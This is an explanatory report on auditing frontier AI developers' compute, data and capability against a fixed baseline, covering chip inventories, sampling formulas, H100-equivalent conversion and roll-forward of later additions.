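# Auditing AI developers' compute, data and capability growth against a baseline

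## What is a baseline audit of an AI developer?

A baseline audit of an AI developer is an independent check of three things as of a fixed date: the computing hardware the company can use, the data it has gathered for building models, and what its models can do. Auditors measure later growth against the resulting record, called the baseline. These audits concern frontier developers, the few firms (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and some others) that build the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the procedures are still proposals, and many borrow from financial audits and inspections of nuclear material.

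An auditor can't verify a claim such as "our compute doubled" without checking the starting figure. If a developer has 100,000 chips today, its chip count has doubled if it had 50,000 a year ago, but grown by only a quarter if it had 80,000. The claim "we have slowed down" compares two rates of growth, so testing it requires at least three dated measurements, taken at the start of the earlier period, where the two periods meet, and at the end of the later period. Without the earliest measurement, the auditor can calculate the recent growth rate but has no earlier rate to compare it with.

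### Units and terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power, and the hardware that supplies it | A developer that "needs more compute" needs more chips, or more hours on them |
| AI chip | A processor suited to the arithmetic of AI models, often called a GPU | Nvidia's H100; Google's TPU v7 |
| Training | The computation that produces or improves a model | A three-month run on 20,000 chips that ends in a new model |
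| Inference | Running a model to get output from it | A chatbot answering a customer |
| FLOP | One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; the total measures the computation in a training run | 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 days perform about 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPU-hour | One AI chip available, or working, for one hour | 1,000 chips offer 24,000 available GPU-hours a day |
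| H100-equivalent (H100e) | A unit that expresses different AI chips as a number of H100s, usually by rated speed | A chip rated at 2.5 times the speed of an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e |

The number of chips a developer has is easily confused with its GPU-hours, which measure how much it uses them over a period. A developer can double its monthly GPU-hours without buying anything by leaving fewer chips idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular reports on how developers use their hardware, and counts spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use as idle. In its invented example of a report, idle chips make up 7% of the total.

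A developer's compute stock measured in H100e can also change when only the conversion ratio changes. For example, a developer with 1,000 H100s and 200 newer chips has 1,500 H100e at a ratio of 2.5, but 1,400 at a ratio of 2. Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish its conversion ratios. For a baseline comparison, the ratios also have to stay the same between the two measurements, or the auditor has to recalculate both totals using the same ratios.

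The cut-off date is when the baseline is fixed. If it is midnight on 31 December, a chip that arrives on 2 January is an addition. A declaration is the developer's own statement of what it holds or has done, before anyone has checked it, such as a spreadsheet listing 1,000 chips at three sites. The audit boundary is the rule for which owned, rented, shared or affiliated resources count as the developer's. For example, it might include chips that the developer rents from a cloud company for more than a month.

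A poorly drawn boundary could let a developer report less compute while using the same amount. If the rule covers only chips that the developer owns, it could sell half of them to an affiliate, immediately rent them back, and report that its stock had halved. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, notes that developers can similarly get around checks tied to location or hardware shipments by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

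### Opening stock, additions, removals

One identity underlies the whole exercise:

opening stock + additions − removals = closing stock

Suppose a developer's baseline on 31 December is 1,000 H100e. Over the next year, 300 arrive and the developer sells or scraps 50. The records then imply a closing stock of 1,000 + 300 − 50 = 1,250, which is growth of 25%. If an auditor visits the sites and counts 1,230, the difference of 20 is unexplained. Perhaps someone scrapped 20 chips without recording it, or the chips are in a crate, or they never arrived.

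An opening declaration is correct if everything in it exists and is described accurately, and complete if it leaves out nothing that should be in it. A list that includes 200 chips nobody ever bought is incorrect, while one that omits a rented site with 200 chips is incomplete even if every line on it is true. Inspectors of nuclear material use the same terms, correctness and completeness, for states' declarations.

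The identity can reveal recorded chips that do not exist, but not chips at a site the developer left out. If 200 of the opening 1,000 chips do not exist, the records still imply 1,250 at the end of the year, but a count finds only 1,050. If the developer has instead left out a site with 200 chips, the auditor counts 1,250 at the listed sites, which matches the records. Suppose the omitted site grows from 200 to 800 chips over the same year. The developer's total has then grown by 71%, from 1,200 to 2,050, but the audit reports 25% growth and no unexplained difference. A match between the count and the records is therefore evidence that the records are correct, but very little evidence that they are complete.

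*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, bases its scheme on the same division, but applies it more to the uses of compute than to the stock. One goal is to verify that declared (self-reported) uses are what the developer claims. The other is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, which requires accounting for the use of known data centres and establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The scheme covers only activity on the scale of thousands of chips for several months, which excludes small users. Many of the technologies the paper discusses do not yet exist or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

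A developer may also have a reason to misstate the opening figure in a particular direction. Under a cap on growth, it benefits from overstating its opening stock, because later purchases then look like a smaller increase. A developer that wants to impress investors may instead understate the stock to make its growth look faster. For example, if it grew from 1,200 chips to 1,450, it could leave 200 out of the baseline and count them later as additions, which would raise its reported growth from 21% to 45%. An auditor should therefore know what the baseline is for before deciding which error to look for hardest.

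### Chips, data and capability behave differently

This arithmetic suits chips because they are physical objects. Each chip is in one building at a time, and removing it lowers that building's count by one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for basing verification on compute: large-scale AI development needs a great deal of it, the hardware fills large, noticeable sites, and its speed, memory and connections can be measured. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so there are few places they can come from.

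Additions and removals are hard to verify for data. Copying a dataset requires no physical delivery, so an addition may leave no trace outside the developer's own systems. Removals are even harder to verify, because a developer can show that it deleted one copy of a file but can hardly show that no other copies remain. Datasets also overlap. If two collections of web text have 10 trillion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 6 trillion appear in both, the developer has 14 trillion distinct tokens, and an auditor who adds the two totals overstates the stock by more than 40%. The UN board lists the provenance of training data among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon, but an auditor could establish where every declared file came from without knowing whether the developer had declared all its files.

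An auditor can measure capability growth only by testing the developer's models at the cut-off date, testing again later, and comparing the results. The more the two tests differ, the less reliable the comparison is. The accounting identity does not apply to capability, because capability is not a stock with additions and subtractions to count.

The most thorough outside measurement so far shows how much the result can depend on the baseline and the choice of analysis. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores into a single scale, which Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. By this measure, Anthropic's models have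 improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other defensible choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. The second is a baseline problem, because if past progress was greater than the record shows, the present acceleration is smaller. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports the same caveat.

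A baseline audit also needs complete data, because an outsider's correct but incomplete list of models can lead to a different answer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included models Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that anyone looking only at the public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He writes that this explanation no longer fits once the recent internal models are added, and that the estimate rises from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9.

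METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If that is right, a baseline that covered only chips would not have shown it. Compute, data and capability need separate baselines because none is a reliable proxy for the others.

### Who wants such an audit

The most pressing demand comes from people who want to be able to slow AI development down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for "pacing" the frontier. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' reasoning that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding everyone to the same rules. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures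 as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing proposal needs a verified inventory of compute and its uses, since the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He thinks that some proposals also need capability measurements and that all would benefit from them. Lifland favours pacing, and no regime has yet tested his argument about what enforcement would require.

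A baseline is also useful for applying risk thresholds. Some developers' policies call for stronger precautions when AI research speeds up by a certain amount, which requires agreement on what the normal speed is. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the Anthropic assessment but read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Whether she is right depends partly on how fast research was moving before.

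States would need baselines for any agreement that limits large-scale AI because, as Baker and colleagues argue, a government is unlikely to restrain its own developers if it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. Investors would want to know whether a company's growth in hardware or capability is real. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared. The same company may therefore face investors who hope to hear that it is growing quickly and governments that hope to hear the opposite.

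### Growth, safety practices, and what exists so far

A baseline audit compares how much compute, data and capability an AI developer has now with how much it had before. This differs from a safety audit, which checks whether the developer's safeguards exist and work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal for outside auditing of these companies, describes a safety audit. It calls for rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Users, policymakers, investors and insurers would rely on the results. Growth and the quality of safeguards can vary independently, so a company could triple its chips while keeping exemplary safeguards. The two audits still use some of the same evidence, such as how a developer allocates its compute, which Brundage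 and colleagues want auditors to see.

Most of the outside work that developers have allowed so far concerns safety. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes the access METR had to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, which studied what the models might do and how well the companies monitored them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators also concern alignment (whether models do as they should) and safeguards. The reports from those agreements are still to come.

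As of December 2026, no audit recording a frontier developer's chips, data and capabilities at a single cut-off date had come to light. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest. It had an outside team, non-public data, about fifteen staff interviews and a defined comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, but it did not check the chips and data Anthropic held. The summary of METR's access that thezvi reproduces includes benchmark scores for internal models, headcount, spending on AI agents and various measures of training compute, but no count of chips or inventory of datasets. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, among other things.

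The redactions went well beyond that. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, though METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and which findings depended on them. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with the company's own analysis of its speed. In auditing terms, that report would be a declaration, which outsiders would need to check like any other.

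## How are a developer's chips counted at the start?

To count a developer's chips, an auditor first decides which chips belong to the developer and on what date. The auditor then obtains a list of them, checks that the listed chips exist and that the chips in the machines are listed, converts the different chips to a common unit, and records what nobody could check. There is no published example to follow, so auditors would have to base the procedure on proposals, outside estimates, and the practice of financial auditors and nuclear inspectors.

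### Whose chips are they?

In its estimates for five developers, Epoch AI counts the compute each one uses, whoever owns it. Counting only owned chips would record two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, as having almost none, because cloud partners own virtually all the compute they use (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX/xAI in 2026.

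Chips rented on long leases are easier to count because the same chips stay with the developer for years. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly this way, so an auditor could list those chips almost as if OpenAI owned them. On-demand rental is harder to count because a cloud company may run a customer's jobs on different machines within the same day. The auditor could list the chips reserved for the developer on the cut-off date and report on-demand use separately, in GPU-hours over a stated period.

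Outsiders can't always tell who uses a site. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user of an Amazon campus in Indiana, because Amazon is widely reported to have built it for Anthropic. It is less sure that Anthropic has exclusive use of an Amazon site in Mississippi. An auditor with access to the leases could see who has the right to use each site.

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get their compute from a parent company. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch tries to count what the parent allocates to frontier AI and basic research, leaving out core business such as recommending advertisements. It also leaves out chips that the parent rents to others, so the Google chips that Anthropic rents don't count as DeepMind's. Research and core business are hard to separate, and Epoch says it doesn't know how much of DeepMind's compute supports core business. A parent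 can also change a developer's share without buying chips. If the baseline records both the parent's total AI chips and the developer's share, a later auditor can tell a transfer within the company from a purchase.

Chips that a cloud partner uses to run the developer's models for the partner's own customers are the hardest to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models this way. Anthropic pays for the compute, books all the revenue, and records the partner's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts.

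Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting on whether to count chips that partners use to run its models, and says this choice may move its estimates by around 10–25%. Microsoft's chips running OpenAI's models may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, while partners' services take up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Two developers in identical positions could therefore truthfully declare different totals. Suppose each controls 100,000 H100e, and partners run its models on another 20,000. The developer that follows Anthropic's accounting would declare 120,000, and the one that follows OpenAI's earlier accounting would declare 100,000.

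Partner-hosted chips earn the developer money, as its own inference chips do, which is a reason to include them, but the developer may have no power to move them to research. If the baseline is for a limit on AI development, the case for leaving them out seems stronger, because the relevant number is how many chips the developer could switch to training. An investor might reasonably prefer the figure that includes them. The auditor can serve both uses by listing these chips on a separate line, and Epoch is considering a separate category for Microsoft's.

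### Rules for what to leave out

A boundary based on company law would encourage developers to split their work among several companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer so that it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. The paper covers the compute used to develop a model, which matters for laws that apply above a certain cost or amount of computation. It doesn't cover how to count a stock of chips, but several of its seven principles apply to that too.

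Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count everything the developer spends on the project, including abandoned training runs and models built only to help train others. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to train V3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a narrower count that excludes repeated computations and discarded branches of a project. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work.

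They do let developers leave out the compute behind free, openly available models and data that others made, and the compute used for work that only reduces risks to society. The second exemption makes sense when counting the compute for a single model, since a law shouldn't discourage safety testing. It would not suit an opening count of chips, because a chip used for safety tests can later be used to train a model.

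Under the remaining principles, developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but must produce an itemised report that an auditor can check and that justifies each estimate and exemption. Laws should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because each measure can reveal errors in the other, and regulators should update the rules regularly. For a chip count, this suggests listing each excluded group of chips with the reason for excluding it, and comparing the total with what the developer paid for computing. The paper leaves detailed standards to future work, so nobody yet knows how well these principles would hold up if a developer's lawyers contested them.

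### The cut-off date and the list

Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for fixing the date. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state's initial report covers all its nuclear material subject to safeguards as of the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Inspectors have to verify the report after that date. Chip counts would also have to be verified afterwards, because an audit team can't be in thirty data centres at once.

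The auditor therefore has to work backwards from a later count. Suppose a team counts 10,400 chips at a site on 20 January, and the records show 500 arrivals and 100 removals since 31 December. The opening stock was 10,400 − 500 + 100 = 10,000. This calculation relies on the records for those 20 days. The auditor should check deliveries close to the cut-off date most carefully, because a developer that wanted a larger opening stock could date a January delivery to December.

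*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier paper by the RAND study's lead author, gives the fullest description of the list itself. An annex imagines a treaty under which states report every cutting-edge AI chip, with its location, technical specifications and a unique identifier, and keep the list up to date. They also report the machines that make the chips. Data-centre chips are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites or destruction facilities, or in transit between them, which limits where inspectors need to look. Baker describes this treaty to show that inspectors could verify chip accounts mostly with methods that nuclear inspectors already use, not to recommend it.

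For one company, much of the list would have to come from its cloud partners, who hold the serial numbers of the chips they rent out. The auditor could ask each partner directly how many chips it had reserved for the developer on the cut-off date, much as financial auditors write to a client's bank to confirm a balance. A partner's reply is better evidence than the developer's spreadsheet, although the partner may also have invested in the developer.

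### From the list to the floor, and back

In Baker's scheme, inspectors choose a random sample of the chip identifiers listed for a site, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they check that each one is there. This catches chips that are on the list but not at the site. An operator might claim that a missing chip left yesterday, so Baker suggests that sites hold every chip for a minimum period between receiving it and shipping it.

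The opposite test starts with the chips in the server rooms. Inspectors count them, read the identifiers on some of them, and look for those identifiers on the list. They also search areas where there should be no chips and compare the building with its declared layout to find concealed rooms. Someone watches the exits during the visit in case staff move chips out of a room before the inspectors reach it.

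These tests are needed even when the totals match. If a list shows 100 racks (cabinets of servers) at a site and the auditor counts 100, five of the listed racks could still be missing, with five unlisted ones in their place. If the missing racks held newer chips than the substitutes, the site has less compute than the list implies. Checking the identifiers would reveal the swap. Baker adds an inspection for tampering, because a genuine identifier is little help if someone has altered the chip.

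All this takes time and may interrupt work. According to an IAEA account that Baker cites, nuclear inventory checks can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days at a large facility and tend to involve a shutdown. For AI chips, Baker assumes in a rough estimate that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, so 300 checks would use up 30,000 chip-days. A developer with 300,000 chips would lose the equivalent of 2.4 hours of its fleet's time, which seems tolerable for a baseline.

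Baker tentatively considers his system highly reliable. He counts at least five layers of defence against keeping many chips at undeclared locations, and three against tampering. But these layers include satellites, monitoring of chip factories, human informants, and inspections of suspicious places. An accounting firm hired by one developer would have few of them, so his assessment doesn't apply to a private audit. Testing the machines against the list works only at sites the auditor knows about, and finding other sites requires different methods.

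Physical counts need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think they could begin immediately if inspectors had access to data centres. Their approach is to first locate the chips, through self-reporting and inspection or by monitoring chip factories, and then track them with cameras or devices on the chips. Without such tracking, the auditor knows where the chips were on the day of the visit but has to rely on records afterwards.

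### How many racks should the auditor check?

Auditors can sample a large fleet instead of checking every rack. The number of racks to check is approximately

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of racks on the list, D is the number of false ones among them, and β is the accepted risk that the sample misses every false rack. A false rack here means one that is missing or doesn't contain the chips on the list.

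If the auditor picks n of the N racks at random, the chance of missing any particular false rack is 1 − n/N, and the chance of missing all D of them is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

For a list of 10,000 racks and an accepted risk of 5%, the auditor needs about 295 checks if 100 racks are false, because 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.9705 and 10,000 × (1 − 0.9705) is 295. If only 10 are false, the auditor needs about 2,590 checks.

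| False racks among 10,000 | Share of the list | Checks needed at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 75 |
| 100 | 1% | 295 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,590 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

Baker gives a similar formula, which treats each pick as independent, as if the auditor could pick the same rack twice. For one round of checks it is log(1 − p)/log(1 − M/N), where p is the desired chance of detection and M of the N items are false. It gives about 298 checks for 100 false racks and 2,994 for 10, slightly more than the auditor needs.

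The auditor has to decide how large an error would matter, which depends on the claim at issue. Suppose a developer lists 10,000 racks at the start and has 12,000 a year later, so it reports growth of 20%. If 400 of the opening racks were false, the true opening figure was 9,600 and the growth was 25%. An auditor who only needs to tell these two cases apart can check about 75 of the listed racks, which gives a 95% chance of including at least one of the 400. Finding one false rack doesn't show how many others there are, so the auditor would then have to check many more.

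When the share of false racks stays the same, the size of the fleet hardly affects how many racks inspectors must check. A list of a million racks with 10,000 false ones needs about 300 checks, nearly the same as a list of 10,000 with 100 false ones. Sampling takes far more checks when a violation involves a tiny share of a huge population. Baker considers an extreme case with 2.5 billion AI chips in the world, where a serious violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching it.

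The formula assumes that the auditor chooses the sample and that the developer can't prepare for it, which is why Baker wants inspections at short notice and at random times. It also assumes that the auditor recognises every false rack it checks. If the auditor would recognise only 80% of them, perhaps because some contain slower chips in convincing cases, it needs about 369 checks instead of 295. An auditor would also do well to sample more heavily from the racks with the newest chips, because a false entry there distorts the total most.

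### What remote checks add

Software could check far more chips than a visiting team can. The nearest tool in use is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service. According to Nvidia, a data-centre operator installs a small program on its servers that reports the chips at each site and their condition. On newer chips, the program also collects measurements of the chip's configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia's servers compare these measurements with reference values and return a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

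A pass is good evidence that an entry in the inventory corresponds to a genuine, unaltered chip. However, the check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Chips from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100, can appear in the inventory but can't be verified this way.

Locating a chip takes a separate measurement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's software estimates location partly from network delays. A signal takes time to travel, so if a chip replies quickly to a server in a known place, it can't be very far from that server. Scher and Thiergart discuss the same idea and its main weakness, which is that someone could extract the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity and have another machine answer in its place. They think this method probably needs more secure chips.

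On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the service, so that they can show US export-control officials which chips they have and where. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that, according to Nvidia, the service currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that it's not known when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers, or what happens to companies that refuse.

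The covered chips are a small share of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Even if all 100,000 covered chips were GB200s, a Blackwell model that counts as 2.53 H100e, they would equal about 2% of that. The new rule also largely doesn't cover the frontier developers, because their main cloud suppliers are American. Nvidia's tool doesn't cover the chips that Google and Amazon design, which make up a large part of Anthropic's fleet.

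Even full coverage would leave two gaps in a developer's baseline. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, and a chip doesn't appear at all if its operator never installed the program. The tool is therefore an easy way to check listed chips against those in the data center, but someone still has to inspect the data center in person to find unlisted ones.

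Auditors would also need to get the location data from the operators. Tom's Hardware reported, before the new rule, that Nvidia does not automatically receive this data from every customer that uses the software. Auditors should ask for the signed results rather than a summary, which an operator could edit.

### Converting the count to H100e

Once the auditor knows how many chips of each type the developer has, it can convert the counts into H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI does this by dividing each chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e.

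Rated speed doesn't account for a chip's memory, which limits how large a model it can hold, or the network between chips, which limits how well they can work together on one model. Scher and Thiergart discuss restricting the network as a way to control training. Groups of 128 chips could have fast connections within each group but very slow ones to everything outside. The chips could still answer users' questions efficiently, but the developer could no longer use them together to train a frontier model, even though the fleet's H100e total would be unchanged.

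The table below converts one mixed fleet of chips into H100 equivalents using each of the three properties. The ratios are invented, round figures.

| Chip | Number | Speed ratio | Memory ratio | Networking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newer chip | 400 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Cloud company's own chip | 1,000 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Total in H100e | | 2,660 | 3,120 | 3,200 |

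The totals differ by up to 20%, and the choice of measure also affects how fast the fleet appears to grow. If the developer buys another 400 of the newer chips, its fleet grows by 38% measured by speed, 29% by memory and 25% by networking. A developer that wanted its growth to look slow would have a reason to argue for measuring by networking.

No single conversion ratio is right for every purpose. Rated speed is the most convenient basis because manufacturers publish it, and it is a reasonable default for a fleet that mostly trains models over good networks. The auditor should still keep the number of chips of each type as the main record, with notes on memory and on how each site connects its chips, because a later auditor could not redo the conversion from an H100e total alone.

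### When nobody saw the opening stock

An auditor will often arrive after the cut-off date, perhaps months later. Financial auditors have the same problem whenever they take on a new client, and International Standard on Auditing 510 requires them to get evidence on whether the opening figures contain errors that would materially affect this year's accounts. They check that last year's closing figures were carried forward correctly, and may review the previous auditor's working papers. For goods in a warehouse, they can count the current stock and work back to the opening amount. If they can't get enough evidence, they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

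A developer's first auditor has no earlier auditor's papers to consult, so working back from a later count becomes both more important and riskier. Suppose the auditor counts 14,000 chips in June, and the records since December show 5,000 arrivals and 1,000 removals. The opening stock comes out as 10,000, and growth as 40%. If 1,000 of the recorded arrivals were already there in December, the true opening stock was 11,000 and the true growth was 27%. The arithmetic still balances, because the false arrivals lower the calculated opening stock and raise the additions by the same amount. To detect them, the auditor needs evidence from before the cut-off date that the developer couldn't have changed afterwards, such as a cloud company's December bill.

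Some of the opening stock will probably stay uncertain, and the baseline should show how much. An invented developer's record might look like this:

| Part of the stock at the cut-off date | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved chips at sites the auditor visited | 70,000 | Counts and random samples |
| Reserved chips at other sites | 20,000 | Cloud companies' written confirmation |
| Other chips the developer lists | 10,000 | Declaration only |
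| Partner-hosted chips, outside the total | 15,000 | Partner's estimate |

The declared total is 100,000 H100e, of which 10,000 are unconfirmed. A full check a year later might find 150,000 within the same boundary. That would be growth of 50% if all the unconfirmed H100e existed at the start, and 67% if none did. An auditor who can't establish how many existed should report both figures.

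## How are later additions of compute reconstructed?

Auditors reconstruct later additions with a roll-forward, which starts from the opening stock, adds recorded arrivals and subtracts recorded removals. Each chip appears in several records with different dates, so the auditor first has to decide which date counts as the date of addition.

### Which date makes a chip an addition?

Suppose a developer buys new chips worth 60,000 H100e. The records might look like this:

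| Record | Invented date | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 3 March, year 1 | The developer intends to buy the chips |
| Delivery record | 20 December, year 1 | The chips reached a particular site |
| Power-on log | 15 February, year 2 | The chips can do work |
| Retirement record | 30 June, year 6 | The developer sold, scrapped or returned them |

The best date for adding owned chips to the measured stock is the day they are delivered to a site inside the audit boundary. From then on, an auditor can count the chips, even in their crates, and compare the supplier's records with the site's. The purchase order date is too early, because the developer can still cancel the order or wait a year for the chips. For rented chips, the equivalent of delivery is the day the cloud company hands them over, which may be later than the formal start of the lease. The power-on date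 matters for GPU-hours, because a chip can't do any work before then.

The opening count has to follow the same rule as the additions. If it included only chips that were running, but additions were counted by delivery date, chips that had been delivered but were not yet running at the cut-off date would never be recorded.

The choice of date can change the apparent pattern of growth. Suppose a developer starts with 500,000 H100e. In the first year it receives 300,000, including the 60,000 it powers on in February, and retires 20,000. In the second year it receives and powers on another 200,000 and retires none.

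| Rule | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | 780,000 | 980,000 | 56% | 26% |
| Power-on date | 720,000 | 980,000 | 44% | 36% |

Growth slows under both rules, but much more sharply when counted by delivery date, so a developer that wanted credit for slowing down would prefer that rule. An auditor who used delivery dates but mistakenly entered 15 February for this batch would move 60,000 H100e of growth from the first year to the second.

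To find such errors, the auditor matches the records for each batch, ideally by serial number, much as accountants compare an order, a delivery note and an invoice before approving a payment. An order with no delivery doesn't count as an addition yet. Chips that appear in the power-on log without a delivery record are more worrying, because they came from somewhere the records don't cover. Retirements also need evidence from outside the developer, such as a buyer's receipt, since a developer could record a chip as scrapped and keep using it.

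Compute can become available years after a developer contracts for it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays Fortune's account of the company's share prospectus, Anthropic has agreements worth $417 billion that begin in 2026–2027 and last from one to 20 years, and has reserved another $125–150 billion of capacity that it expects to become available in 2028–2031. Counting all of this as growth in 2026 would badly overstate the company's stock of compute that year.

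Payments may be a better guide to when capacity arrives. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. An auditor could therefore compare the payment dates with the cloud companies' records of when they handed over chips.

Suppliers' filings are another source of evidence. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors, uses them to trace Anthropic's commitments. It lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, with delivery spread across 2027 and 2028. It also found a reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. Filings can therefore confirm a delivery, but a missing filing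 is only weak evidence that no delivery took place.

Governments may soon hold some delivery records as well. A US export rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that buyers with headquarters in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. An auditor with access to those reports could check them against a developer's list for sites in these five countries, but the reports wouldn't cover deliveries inside the US.

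Comparing year-end stocks can miss short rentals. If a developer rents chips in July and returns them in November, they appear in neither the opening count nor the closing one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 at about $5 billion. The auditor can record when rented chips arrive and when they are returned, but needs GPU-hours to measure how much computing the developer got from them.

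### When the count and the records disagree

The developer in the example above should have 780,000 H100e at the end of the first year, going by delivery dates:

500,000 + 300,000 − 20,000 = 780,000

Suppose the auditor counts 768,000 H100e. The unexplained difference is 12,000 H100e, or 1.5% of the expected stock. Whether that is suspicious depends on how accurate the four figures are. If their errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. With standard deviations of 3,000 for the opening count, 3,000 for the closing count, 2,500 for additions and 900 for retirements, the combined figure is about 5,000.

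The gap is then 12,000 / 5,000 = 2.4 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution and no chips are missing, a shortfall this large would occur less than 1% of the time. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone hid chips. The auditor would first look for innocent causes, such as a delivery booked too early or a mistake in converting one type of chip.

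The chip count has some error because part of the total comes from samples, cloud companies' confirmations and estimates of the developer's share of a shared fleet. If the auditor had a complete list of serial numbers for every site, the count would have almost no error, and the auditor could ask about each missing chip individually.

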